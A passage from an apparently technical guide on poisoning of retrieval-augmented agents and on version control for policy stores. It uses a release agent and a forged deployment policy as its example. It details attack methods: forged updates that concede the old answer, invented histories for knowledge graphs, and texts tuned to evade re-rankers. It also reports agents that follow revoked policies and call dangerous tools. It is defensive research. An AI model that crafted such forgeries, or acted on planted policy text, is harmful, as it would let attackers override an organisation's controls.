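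The researchers also varied the document's treatment of the true answer, with and without an invented account of how the correction came about. These are the success rates on 100 NQ questions:

| Treatment of the true answer | No account of a correction | With an account |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 55% | 60% |
| Denies it | 64% | 73% |
| Concedes it as the earlier record | 65% | 82% |

Attacks that concede the truth clearly work better than those that leave it out. They also do nine points better than attacks that deny it, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.078). Including an account of the correction adds the most when the attacker has conceded the old answer, and this combination also most resembles an ordinary policy update.

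The preliminary questions may not matter much. Without them, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 73% on NQ and by five points on HotpotQA, and it did not fall on MS MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume it is safe just because outsiders can't chat with its agent.

A month earlier, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had independently published a similar attack in *ToxicRAG*. The attack adds a long list of authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer, and it succeeded for 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the question set and the model. These rates are weaker evidence than they look. For the NQ question set, the researchers indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages linked to their questions and added 100 planted documents, so nearly half the store was false. They also used models of only 4 to 8 billion parameters,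 ran each test once and evaluated no defences.

The top search result is a poor test of whether an attack succeeds, just as it was for outdated text. Under ToxicRAG, a planted document ranked first for only 47% of the NQ questions, but the attack succeeded for at least 86%. Under the simpler version of CorruptRAG, a planted document ranked first for 85%, but the attack succeeded for at most 58%.

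### An invented history in a knowledge graph

Some systems use graph-based retrieval, often called GraphRAG, instead of searching passages directly. A language model extracts entities and relations from the documents and links them in a knowledge graph. For the deployment policy, the graph might link "production release" to "two reviewers". The software then groups closely connected parts into communities and writes a summary of each. This structure makes ordinary poisoning less effective, because a bare false claim shares few links with the genuine material and ends up in a small, isolated cluster that ranks low.

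In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) got around this with an invented history. The attacker starts from the true fact and its date, then writes a chain of events leading to the false claim, dated later (in practice, the day of the attack). The attacker also invents an earlier stage from which the true fact supposedly developed. This puts the true fact in the middle of the story, so the graph software connects the false material to the genuine material around it.

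The paper explains the effect with conditional perplexity, a measure of how hard a new text Y is to predict from existing text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|),

where |Y| is the length of Y in tokens. A gradual story should have a lower perplexity than a flat contradiction, because each step follows from the one before. The derivation assumes that the invented steps are easy to predict, so an experiment that removed them is better evidence. On one set of questions about stories, the attack succeeded for 63% of the questions with both invented links and 37% with neither.

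The type of search matters a great deal. These are averages over three question sets:

| Attack | GraphRAG, search by entity and relation | GraphRAG, search by community summary | Ordinary passage search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 40% | 11% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG | 54% | 19% | 80% |
| KEPo, one target at a time | 72% | 32% | 80% |

A team that uses ordinary passage search learns little from testing KEPo separately. If the agent uses a knowledge graph, low success rates for older attacks don't prove that it is safe. Rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands each lowered KEPo's success by less than one point. This is unsurprising because KEPo plants an invented history, which contains no commands.

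### Why reading more closely doesn't settle it

Suppose the release agent finds version 1, version 2 and a text announcing version 3. Whether that announcement is genuine is a question about evidence, and Bayes' rule shows what the texts can contribute:

odds(genuine, given the texts) = odds(genuine beforehand) × P(texts, if genuine) / P(texts, if forged).

A genuine version 3 would contradict version 2, mention the replacement, carry a recent date and name an approver. A competent forgery would do the same. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so reading the texts barely changes the odds that the update is genuine. A more capable model will catch more of the clumsy forgeries, but it can't find evidence that isn't in the texts.

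Other pages that repeat the two-reviewer rule are weak evidence that it still applies, because they would be there even if the rule had changed last night. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources before the system overturns an established fact. This would stop many of the attacks in their tests, but it would also block genuine changes to company policy, because a new policy is usually the only document with the new rule on the day it comes out.

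A record of which document replaced which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the documents' text. If every genuine update comes with an entry by an authorised publisher, and a forger can't create one, a missing entry is strong evidence of forgery. An unversioned store has no such entries, even for genuine updates, so their absence doesn't help detect forgeries. This makes Zhao and colleagues' other recommendation, cryptographic proof of a document's origin, more promising.

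Astute RAG was the most effective defence against logic hijacking, cutting the attack's success rate on NQ from 82% to 30%. However, it is a poor fit for internal policies because it works by comparing retrieved text with what the model already knows.

### A forged version 3 under three rules

In the running example, an attacker might place a forged version 3 of the deployment policy in a supplier documents folder that the overnight job indexes. In the forgery, the attacker acknowledges that version 2 required two reviewers, describes this as a temporary measure after the bad release, and announces a return to one reviewer. The similarity scores below are invented.

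| Document | Similarity to the question | Date added | Reviewers required | Added by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.80 | January 2025 | One | Head of engineering |
| Version 2 | 0.79 | March 2026 | Two | Head of engineering |
| Forged version 3 | 0.86 | November 2026 | One | Supplier account |

Similarity ranking puts the forged version first because the attacker wrote it to match the question. If the prompt includes three passages, two of them require only one reviewer, because the forgotten version 1 has the same requirement as the forgery. If the prompt includes only two, version 2 is left out and the model never receives the correct rule. Deleting version 1 would remove its accidental support for the forgery and bring version 2 back into the prompt, but the forgery would still rank first.

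A newest-wins rule would have solved the original problem, because it prefers version 2 to version 1. When the store also contains a forged version 3, the rule passes only the forgery to the model. The attacker's text no longer has to be persuasive, because nothing in the prompt competes with it. The date-aware re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested would also give the forgery a bonus for wording that says it replaces an earlier version, which the genuine version 2 lacks.

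Accurate timestamps don't fix this, because the forged file did arrive last. Dates taken from the document's own text are worse, because an attacker can date the forgery a year ahead so that it also outranks next week's genuine version 4. A team should therefore not adopt a newest-wins rule until it has restricted who can add a version.

Under the third rule, only an approved publisher can declare a successor to a document. For the deployment policy, the store accepts this declaration only from the head of engineering. Version 2 has such a declaration and the forged version 3 doesn't, so version 2 stays in force whatever the forgery's similarity, date or wording. The rule must also control what enters the prompt, because the model may follow the forged file if the search still returns it as an ordinary supplier document. For a question about release approval, the agent should receive the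 policy only from the policy record.

This rule requires someone to record every succession, including the one from version 1 to version 2 that nobody wrote down. It fails if the attacker takes over the head of engineering's account or persuades that person to approve the forgery.

### How far re-rankers reduce poisoning

Many production systems already have another possible defence, a re-ranker that judges relevance, not dates. It is a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained re-rankers on 1,000 ordinary examples per question set, with no poisoned texts among them. The search returned 100 candidates, and the five that the re-ranker scored highest went to the model. The researchers planted five texts for each of 500 questions. These are the success rates on NQ with Llama 3 8B and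 a re-ranker called MiniLM:

| Attack | Without re-ranker | With re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 85% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% |
| New attack, no access to the re-ranker | 92% | 63% |
| New attack, tuned against the re-ranker | 82% | 72% |

The first three attacks place a copy of the question in the planted text. This works well against a comparison of embeddings, but a re-ranker can detect that the question doesn't fit the passage around it. The researchers also found that appending the question to every candidate before scoring largely removes the advantage of copying it. The re-ranker also raised accuracy without any attack from 33% to 37%.

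Yang and colleagues then wrote planted texts to suit a re-ranker, using fluent, confident prose that answers the question directly and stays on the subject. This brought the success rate back up to 63%. With access to the re-ranker, they could also search for tiny character changes that raise a text's score. These changes altered about 1% of the text and brought the success rate to 72%. An attacker could plausibly have such access because many teams use publicly available re-rankers. On HotpotQA, texts tuned against MiniLM succeeded for 73% of the questions when the system used MiniLM, and still succeeded for 66% when it used a different re-ranker.

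Allowing five planted texts per question is generous to the attacker. With only one planted text, the tuned attack succeeded for 59% of the NQ questions and 32% of the MS MARCO questions.

A re-ranker is useful because it removes most crude forgeries and has few drawbacks. But it scores documents by relevance, so a well-written forged policy can still score highly for a question about that policy. The main tests of logic hijacking did not include a re-ranker, so its effect on the most careful forged updates is unclear.

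### How realistic the attacks are

Published attack success rates depend heavily on the test. The reworded CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–95% of the NQ questions in its original paper, but on 42–78% when Zhao and colleagues ran it against other models. AuthChain's success rate fell from 74–81% to 54–63%. Xu and colleagues warn that success rates from different papers can't be ranked directly, because the attackers have different access and budgets. Apart from Gemma 4, the models named in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are also a poor guide to how the newest models would perform.

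All these attacks assume the attacker can get a text into the store, and how realistic that is depends on the store. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Chen and colleagues assume that the system crawls public websites. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested public knowledge bases, and that private stores with strict access controls need separate study. Such stores can still be attacked, though. ConfusedPilot, for example, works through planted enterprise documents.

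A large store offers little protection against planted documents. PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and logic hijacking all worked on stores of millions of passages, because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question. For the release agent, those might be the two genuine versions of the policy and a few pages that mention them. Very small test stores, such as ToxicRAG's, are still misleading because planted documents can make up a large share of them.

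The attacks also assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. That is hard with a general chatbot but easy with the release agent, which needs the number of reviewers for every release. The exact wording matters little. When Chang and colleagues reworded the questions, AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six percentage points on any of the six models, and on HotpotQA it mostly rose. On GPT-3.5, success fell more after three rounds of related dialogue, from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on NQ, perhaps because the earlier turns contained support for the right answer.

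Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 cover attacks on questions the attacker can't know in advance, or attacks that extract unknown content from the store. Only two of the 56 defence papers address such attacks. Defences that pass a test with fixed questions may therefore do worse against an attacker who targets a whole subject, such as everything the company has written about deployments.

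### Running the test

The release agent's owners can build a test from 100 rules that the agent currently gets right, using the same dummy tools as in the audit. For each rule, an employee writes two new versions, a genuine update and a forgery, that are similar in style, length and date. The genuine update goes in through the normal publishing route, and the forgery through a channel that an outsider could use, such as the supplier folder. They go into separate copies of the store so that they don't compete.

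The genuine updates are necessary because an agent that ignores every new document would otherwise get a perfect score. Some invented results show how to read the outcome:

| New document | Search returned it | Agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine update | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Forged update | 70 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The agent followed 56 of the 100 forged updates, an attack success rate of 56%. The search returned only 70 of the forgeries, so the agent followed 80% of those it saw, compared with 88 of 96 genuine updates (92%). It hardly distinguishes between the two. Most of the failed attacks failed because the search missed the forgery, and an attacker could get many of those forgeries returned by rewording them. The 80% rate is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

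The owners should score the recorded tool call, not whether the attacker's answer appears in the output. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output contained the attacker's answer, which gave a success rate of 97% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions (NQ). When they checked the outputs by hand, the rate was 92%.

After a change to the store, such as the approved-publisher rule, the owners can run both halves of the test again. The agent should then act on almost no forgeries and still follow about 88 genuine updates. If it acts on fewer of both, it has probably just become worse at accepting new documents.

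## Making retrieval return only the version in force

A rule that only the head of engineering can replace the deployment policy has no effect until the search applies it. Once version 2 is in force, the prompt must include only that version. A team can do this in four ways: delete version 1, keep it out of the index, leave it in the index and filter by status at query time, or index the version history itself.

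The choice depends largely on whether anyone will ask about the past. Version 2 took effect in March 2026. If an auditor asks in December whether a release from February had enough reviewers, the answer is in version 1. An agent that can find only version 2 will report a violation that never happened.

| Choice | Questions about today | Questions about the past | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old versions | Safe once the derived copies are gone too | No answer | Nobody can check what the agent read |
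| Keep them out of the index | Safe if the indexing job knows which files are current | A person can search the archive, but the agent can't | The old text survives in the archive |
| Filter by status at query time | Safe if the status is right and every search applies the filter | Possible if the store also records dates | Text and status stay together |
| Index the version history | Safe if the system picks the right version for the question | Possible, including questions about what changed | The index also holds the changes between versions |

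Deleting old versions has the most serious drawbacks because it also makes mistakes permanent. For example, a store that deletes version 2 when a forged version 3 arrives loses the genuine rule.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested how well an index of only current versions handles questions about other dates. They collected 32,436 versions of articles in French tax law and wrote 209 questions, each about the rule in force on a particular date. France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. Averaged over 11 models, 2.7% of answers were right when the index held only current versions, and 98.3% were right when it held all versions and the search took the date into account. The 2.7% is low partly by design, since all but one of the questions have an answer that no longer appears in the current text.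 The more informative 98.3% suggests that decades of old versions can share an index with the current ones if the search uses dates, although 84% of the questions also gave the article number, which made the right article easier to find.

### How close a cleaned index comes

Keeping old versions out of the index requires no new search software and may be enough for an agent that only needs the current rules. Sulpovar and colleagues ran their stale-version test on keyword indexes with and without archived documents, and on ContextNest's selector. A selector is a query on tags, such as "runbook" and "incident", that returns only published documents with those tags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 30 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

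| Retrieval method | Answers that passed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 97% (29 of 30) | 215 |
| Keyword index with archived versions | 93% (28 of 30) | 655 |
| Keyword index, current versions only | 90% (27 of 30) | 725 |

The cleaned index answered two fewer questions correctly than the selector. The 95% Wilson intervals are 83% to 99% for the selector and 74% to 97% for the cleaned index, so the test can't establish which is more accurate. The cleaned index held no archived text, so archived text can't have caused its failures. One question asked what defines a SEV1 incident, the most serious kind. Both keyword indexes returned three unrelated documents, and the model correctly replied that they didn't contain the answer.

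The selector found the right runbook because somebody had tagged it and the query named the right tags. Real users don't attach tags to their questions, so a deployed agent would have to choose them itself. In an earlier run of ten questions on a store without old versions, the keyword index passed nine and the selector eight. The selector's clearer advantage is its token use, which was about a third of the keyword index's.

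Selectors also return the same documents every time. In the determinism test, which exposed the unstable embedding index, the selector and the keyword search never varied. Sulpovar and colleagues measured the variation with Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of documents that two result lists share by the number that appear in either. The embedding index averaged 0.61, and 0.21 on its worst query. Each search returned three documents, and two lists of three with one document in common score 0.2. On that query, then, two runs agreed on about one document. An auditor who wants to repeat a search and get the same result can use ordinary keyword search for this, provided the store hasn't changed.

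### Filtering before ranking

If old versions stay in the index, each chunk needs a status and dates, and the search needs a condition. A chunk of version v is in force at time t if

status(v) = approved and start(v) ≤ t < end(v).

The release agent gets version 2 when t is set to now, and the auditor gets version 1 from the same index when t is set to 10 February.

The search should discard every chunk that fails this condition before ranking the rest. The date-aware re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested counts recency as only part of a chunk's score, so an older chunk can still outrank a newer one if its similarity is high enough. Wang, Jin and colleagues rejected such weighting for this reason when they built a commercial service that answers questions about Chinese administrative rules, described in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026). Their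 service filters by version, region, date and type of applicant before ranking.

On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, the service scored 97.7 and a hosted retrieval product scored 88.1. The filter may explain only part of the gap, because the two systems also differ in search method, language model and index, and Wang and colleagues' company sells the service.

They also argue for storing the status in a separate field instead of writing it into the text of each chunk. The store has no record that version 1 is out of date until version 2 arrives. If the status is part of the text, every chunk of version 1 then needs a new embedding, whereas a separate field needs one update. A team can still add the end date to the prompt when it deliberately shows the model an old version.

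A strict filter removes the right document altogether if its status is wrong, whereas a weighting scheme might still rank a mislabelled version 2 second. Wang and colleagues' service uses a model to extract the attributes, has people review them, and lets an attribute exclude documents only when the extraction is confident enough. If too little evidence remains, the service relaxes its filters one at a time and declines to answer if that fails. In the same situation, the release agent should stop and ask a person rather than relax its status filter, because relaxing it would bring version 1 back.

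### Marked as revoked but still returned

A search may ignore a status field even when the store has one. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested for this in September on five agent-memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). These systems store facts for an agent and return them in later sessions. Some use soft revocation, which marks a replaced fact as invalid but keeps it for audit.

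The study has nine scenarios. In eight, a current policy forbids something that a revoked policy allowed. One of these is almost the same as the release agent's situation, because the revoked policy required only one reviewer for a deployment. Others involve exporting personal data, deleting backups and waiving multi-factor authentication. In the ninth, the revoked record is a stored instruction to grant access.

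The researchers loaded the two records by direct or indirect insertion. For direct insertion, they wrote the records in the system's own format, including the revocation mark. For indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text about the change and relied on the system to infer that one policy had replaced the other. The system then retrieved the facts closest to an ordinary question, and one of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The models received the text of each fact without its status or date, as they would in a typical application. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and model ten times.

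Revocation failed in three ways:

- The system never recorded it. Given ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies in all nine scenarios and marked neither as revoked.
- The system recorded it but hid it from the application. Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios, but its search results omit the mark, so a developer can't filter on it.
- The mark was visible, but the search didn't enforce it. Graphiti returns revoked facts by default, and mem0 does so if a developer turns on a setting that includes expired records.

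To measure the effect of the unenforced mark, Shen and colleagues used direct insertion on Graphiti and on mem0 with that setting on. Both returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The researchers suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

| Defence | What it does | Unsafe actions |
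|---|---|---|
| None | Passes every search result to the model | 43.1% |
| Prompt warning | Tells the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Status filter | Leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% |

The warning helped little because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was superseded. The output filter looks better than it should because the researchers gave it the revoked texts to compare against. Only the status filter, alone or combined with the warning, stopped every unsafe action.

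Half of the trials behind the 43.1% figure used a mem0 setting that is off by default, so the figure doesn't describe all five products. With the default, mem0 withheld the expired record and the models took no unsafe action in 810 trials. When the researchers changed only that setting, 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model went from safe to unsafe, and none went the other way. A developer who turns the setting on to support audits could accidentally expose the agent to expired records.

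The 43% average also covers large differences between scenarios. In the four scenarios whose system prompt contained no relevant rule, the models took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials. The rate for the deployment policy, one of those four, was 77.8%, which is a better guide to the release agent's risk than the average. In the five scenarios whose system prompt forbade the action, the rate was 12.9%, and most of those cases came from the backup scenario. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the prompt doesn't account for the whole gap. Rates by model ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and stronger models weren't consistently safer.

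### Exposure times response

Shen and colleagues split the unsafe-action rate into two factors:

P(unsafe) = P(exposed) × P(unsafe | exposed).

An agent is exposed if the search returns the revoked policy. A complete formula would also include a term for unsafe actions by agents that weren't exposed. The study found no such actions in 2,430 trials without the revoked policy, so the formula here omits that term.

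Exposure was 1 in the two configurations behind the 43.1%, so that figure measures only the models' response. The prompt warning lowered the response to 0.372 but left exposure at 1. The status filter lowered exposure to 0, so the product of exposure and response is 0 for any model.

In most stores, exposure will be somewhere in between. Suppose the search returns the old text for 38% of questions, as in the invented audit, and the agent acts on it 78% of the time, as in the deployment scenario. The unsafe rate is then 0.38 × 0.78, or 30%. A prompt warning with the same proportional effect as in the study would reduce it to 26%, while an imperfect filter that left exposure at 2% would reduce it to 1.6%. A team can measure exposure by running searches without the agent, which takes little enough compute to repeat after every rebuild of the index.

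### Where the status filter stops working

In these trials, each agent read once, decided once and saved nothing. Many real agents save their decisions, so the researchers ran a further test on Graphiti. They used runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and stored its decision as an ordinary record. With the status filter on, later agents still took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of these runs, because the saved decision was a current record and the filter did not remove it.

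The effect was smaller when the decisions went through Graphiti's normal ingestion. Only 6% of them stayed active, and the later agents' unsafe rate with the filter was 8% to 13%. A saved decision is derived from the policy behind it, so if the release agent records that one reviewer was enough, that note should become invalid when version 1 does.

Having a second agent review the first adds little protection if both search the same store without a filter. In tests of this setup, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had done so. When the filter covered every agent's search, no agent chose the unsafe action.

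The agents also had decoy tools, such as a shell and a channel for sending data out. With no defence, they called a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left that rate unchanged, because the revoked policy permitted actions that the guardrail didn't class as dangerous. The status filter reduced the rate to 2.2%. The remaining cases show that agents sometimes call a dangerous tool even when they haven't been exposed to the revoked policy.

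### A guard for stores that hide the status

On a system like Zep, the application has no status to filter on. Shen and colleagues address this with a guard, a program between the agent and the memory system that checks each set of search results. The guard withholds any record marked as revoked, then compares the remaining records in pairs and withholds the older one where two conflict.

The guard treats two texts as conflicting if they concern the same subject and assert incompatible things. To compare subjects, it reduces each text x to its set of content words, W(x), and calculates

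containment(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|).

The guard withholds the older of two texts if their content-word overlap is at least 0.45 and they are incompatible. Texts count as incompatible if they contain opposite words, different numbers of negations, or quantities with no value in common. For example, "A production release needs 2 reviewers" and "A production release needs 1 reviewer" share four of five content words, an overlap of 0.8, and their quantities differ, so the guard would withhold the older sentence.

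When the revocation mark was visible, the guard performed the same as the status filter because both read the same field. The guard's comparison of texts helps when no mark exists. After indirect insertion on mem0, the status filter still allowed 5 unsafe actions in 810 trials with the default setting and 24 with expired records included, while the guard allowed none with either setting.

The guard did much less for Zep, where unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315 of 810. Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked facts. Unsafe actions rose slightly on cognee, from 44 to 53, and on Graphiti, from 81 to 83. Across all the systems, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current facts after indirect insertion.

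A word-based test can't distinguish a replacement from an exception, so such mistakes are hard to avoid. A sentence such as "For urgent fixes, a release needs 1 reviewer" would also conflict with the two-reviewer rule. If the exception is older, the guard would hide it even though it is still valid.

An early version of the guard had a more serious fault. When it had no dates for two conflicting records, it decided which was older from the order of the search results, which reflects similarity rather than age. On a system that supplied no dates, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe-action rate went from 0% to 100%. The published version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older. When the guard reports a conflict, the release agent should hold the release until a person has checked it.

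Even with dates, the guard only picks the newest version, so a forged version 3 with a recent date would make it withhold the genuine version 2. Shen and colleagues' scenarios don't include forgeries, because they were studying genuine policies that were no longer valid. They call the missing control retrieval-time validity, a check that a record is still in force when the agent reads it. Checking a document's origin can't replace this control, because version 1 came from the head of engineering and would pass.

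### Indexing the version history

VersionRAG, the system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built, keeps every version searchable and decides for each question which part of the history to use. It distinguishes three types of query:

- Content retrieval covers the text of a particular version, such as how many reviewers version 1 required.
- Version retrieval covers the list of versions, such as which versions of the deployment policy exist.
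- Change retrieval covers the differences, such as which version introduced the second reviewer.

During indexing, the system builds a graph that links each document to its versions in order, and each version to its chunks. It also stores the changes between neighbouring versions. A language model extracts these changes from a changelog if one exists. Otherwise, the system compares the two texts and a model describes the differences. At query time, a model classifies each question as being about content or changes, and identifies the document and version. The system then searches only that version's chunks, or the stored changes if the question is about what changed.

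Stuhlmann and colleagues tested VersionRAG and plain retrieval on the same software and legal questions, with the same four language models. VersionQA-Software covers 882 document versions, and VersionQA-Legal covers 355 versions of five UK Acts. Each range below runs from the weakest to the strongest result among the four models.

| System | Software | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 34–58% | 21–26% |
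| VersionRAG without stored changes | 79–87% | 65–70% |
| Full VersionRAG | 84–94% | 68–75% |

Most of the improvement doesn't require a graph. With one of the models, a plain filter on document and version tags in an ordinary vector database gave correct answers to 85.5% of the software questions. The graph without stored changes reached 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the full system, with stored changes, reached 94.4%. A team can therefore start with tags and add stored changes if people need to ask what changed and when. Stored changes matter most when no document mentions the change. Without them, accuracy on software questions about such changes fell by 28 points on average.

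Stuhlmann and colleagues also tested VersionRAG on an incomplete archive. They kept only 26% of the versions and repeated 107 questions about unmentioned changes. VersionRAG identified the exact version for only 20% of them, down from 82%, but it still placed 85% of the changes between the correct pair of surviving versions. An auditor with gaps in the archive might learn that the second reviewer became compulsory between January and June, but not in which version.

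VersionRAG still needs the condition on status and dates to determine which version is in force. Its graph records the order of versions but not whether they were approved, so a draft version 3 would count as the latest version. It also doesn't translate calendar dates into versions, which the auditor's question about February requires. Finally, it assumes that each document has a single line of versions, so a company with separately revised deployment policies for two products would have to treat them as two documents.

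An agent that can access the history should not see all of it by default. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) asked a small model 130 questions about current values in software. The model gave the old value in 0.8% of its answers when the context contained only the current value, and in 14.6% when the context also contained the old one, in the form "was A; is now B". The release agent should receive only the current policy, and the auditor's tool can request the history separately.

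### Detecting replacements automatically

Filters and version indexes both need a record that version 2 replaced version 1. Where no such record exists, software can try to infer the replacement, for example by assuming that a new text replaces an old one it closely resembles. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this idea on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Average cosine similarity to the original statement was nearly the same for contradictions (0.81) and restatements (0.80). Similarity identified restatements with an AUROC of 0.59, which is the probability that a randomly chosen restatement scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5.

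Yadav's own system, MemStrata, instead breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as (production release, reviewers required, 2). If the store has a current entry with the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata closes that entry and opens a new one. Searches return only open entries, while the closed ones remain in the store with their dates.

On four small synthetic test sets, when the model had to answer, it gave the old value for 15% to 40% of questions with plain retrieval and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. The test statements came from templates, and MemStrata recognised about 97% of the replacements. On less tidy text, extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time.

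A follow-up on real software shows that the method has a narrow range. In *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), Yadav found that only 130 of 707 fixes to open-source projects (18.4%) changed a single identifiable value. On those 130, plain retrieval gave the old value for 36% of questions and MemStrata for almost none. But Yadav kept a fix only if MemStrata's extractor could parse both the old and the new statement, so the result is little evidence of how MemStrata would handle the other 82%. A policy that requires two reviewers, one of them from the security team except at weekends, would be just as hard to reduce to one value.

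The same study found a bug that anyone building such a system should test for. MemStrata ignored case and punctuation when it compared values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old value.

### When an old document comes back

Automatic replacement has a more basic problem, because an old statement looks new when the system reads it again. In an unversioned store, this can happen when someone moves version 1 to another folder and the overnight job indexes it as a new file. Yadav tested this in *When Old Facts Return* by feeding the 130 old statements into MemStrata again after the new ones. MemStrata treated each repeated statement as a new change, so its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%, compared with 53.1% for plain retrieval.

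The store can fix this by never reactivating a value it has already retired. This rule restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it also blocks genuine reverts. If the company decides next year that one reviewer is enough, the store will keep returning the two-reviewer requirement.

Yadav proves that no deterministic method can handle both moved files and restored rules if it uses only the values and their order. Suppose the store receives "one reviewer", then "two reviewers", then "one reviewer" again. The right answer is two if the last statement comes from a moved file, but one if it comes from a decision to restore the old rule. The input is the same in both cases, so the method gives the same answer and must be wrong in one of them. Getting both right requires information about whether anyone decided to change the rule.

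Ranking sources by trust supplies part of that information. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which a language model extracts facts and fixed rules decide which value is current. A new value replaces the current one only if its source ranks at least as high. User messages, tool results and code changes rank highest, documents come next, and the agent's own messages can never set a value. That last rule would also prevent the failure in Shen and colleagues' test, where a saved decision became a current fact. LEDGER dates each value, so it can still answer questions about the past.

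In a synthetic test of coding agents, a version of LEDGER that also searches past conversations answered 91.1% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that received the full history. But LEDGER's ranking of users' statements above documents doesn't suit the release agent, because an engineer's chat remark that one reviewer is enough would outrank the new policy document. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a newer, correct document can't override an older statement by a user. The ranking also doesn't solve the moved-file problem, because versions 1 and 2 are both documents and rank equally.

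Adding a file to the store should therefore not, by itself, change which version of the deployment policy is in force. Automatic detection can suggest that version 2 replaces version 1, and the head of engineering can confirm or reject this. The confirmation should state which version takes effect and when. If the company goes back to requiring one reviewer, the head of engineering can publish the old text as version 4, with its own start date. Any stray copy of version 1 is then still treated as withdrawn, even if somebody saved it recently.

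## Signing documents and keeping a tamper-evident history

If only the head of engineering may declare a new version of the deployment policy, the store needs a way to verify that a declaration came from that person. A name in a metadata field isn't enough, because anyone who can edit the field can type the name. Cryptography can provide better evidence, but it is easy to confuse a guarantee that the text is unaltered with a guarantee that an authorised person approved it or that it is the latest version. A policy that is provably unaltered and approved can still be nine months out of date.

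### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Finding two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and no publicly known shortcut makes it practical.

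A fingerprint shows whether a text has changed since somebody recorded it. However, a person who can edit both the policy and the fingerprint stored beside it can replace the two together. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of linked keys. The head of engineering keeps the private key secret, and everyone else can have the public key. With H as the hash function, the signing software computes

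signature = Sign(private key, H(document)),

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, H(document), signature),

which returns "valid" only if the document is the one that the private key signed. Forging a signature without the private key is impractical as long as the algorithm remains sound. Algorithms do age, so the store should record which one it used and allow for a replacement.

The agent's software also needs a protected list of whose key may approve which documents. Otherwise it would accept a forged version 3 with a supplier's valid signature. The signature should cover the document's name, version number and dates as well as its text. Suppose the head of engineering has also signed a policy for test systems that requires only one reviewer. If the signature covers only the text, an attacker can file that text as the production policy, and the signature will still verify.

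A signature on the ten-page policy doesn't let the agent check a 512-token chunk of it, because the chunk has a different fingerprint, so an index administrator could rewrite the chunk without being detected. One solution is to use the index only for finding passages. The search returns the document, version and position of a match, and the software fetches the signed file, verifies it and cuts the passage from there. Alternatively, the head of engineering can sign a list of fingerprints for the policy's dozen chunks, but will have to sign a new list whenever the chunk size changes. With either method, an attacker who alters the embeddings can still keep the policy out of the search results, but can't change its wording.

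### A hash chain for the deployment policy

Suppose the company keeps a history of the policy in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. The fingerprint of entry n is

eₙ = H(eₙ₋₁ ‖ fₙ ‖ dₙ),

where fₙ is the fingerprint of the policy text, dₙ contains details such as the version, approver and date, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word instead. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

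| Entry | Event | Text fingerprint | Previous entry | This entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2025: version 1 approved | 7c1e | start | 41d9 |
| 2 | March 2026: version 2 approved, replaces version 1 | b052 | 41d9 | e6a3 |
| 3 | September 2026: annual review confirms version 2 | b052 | e6a3 | 90bf |

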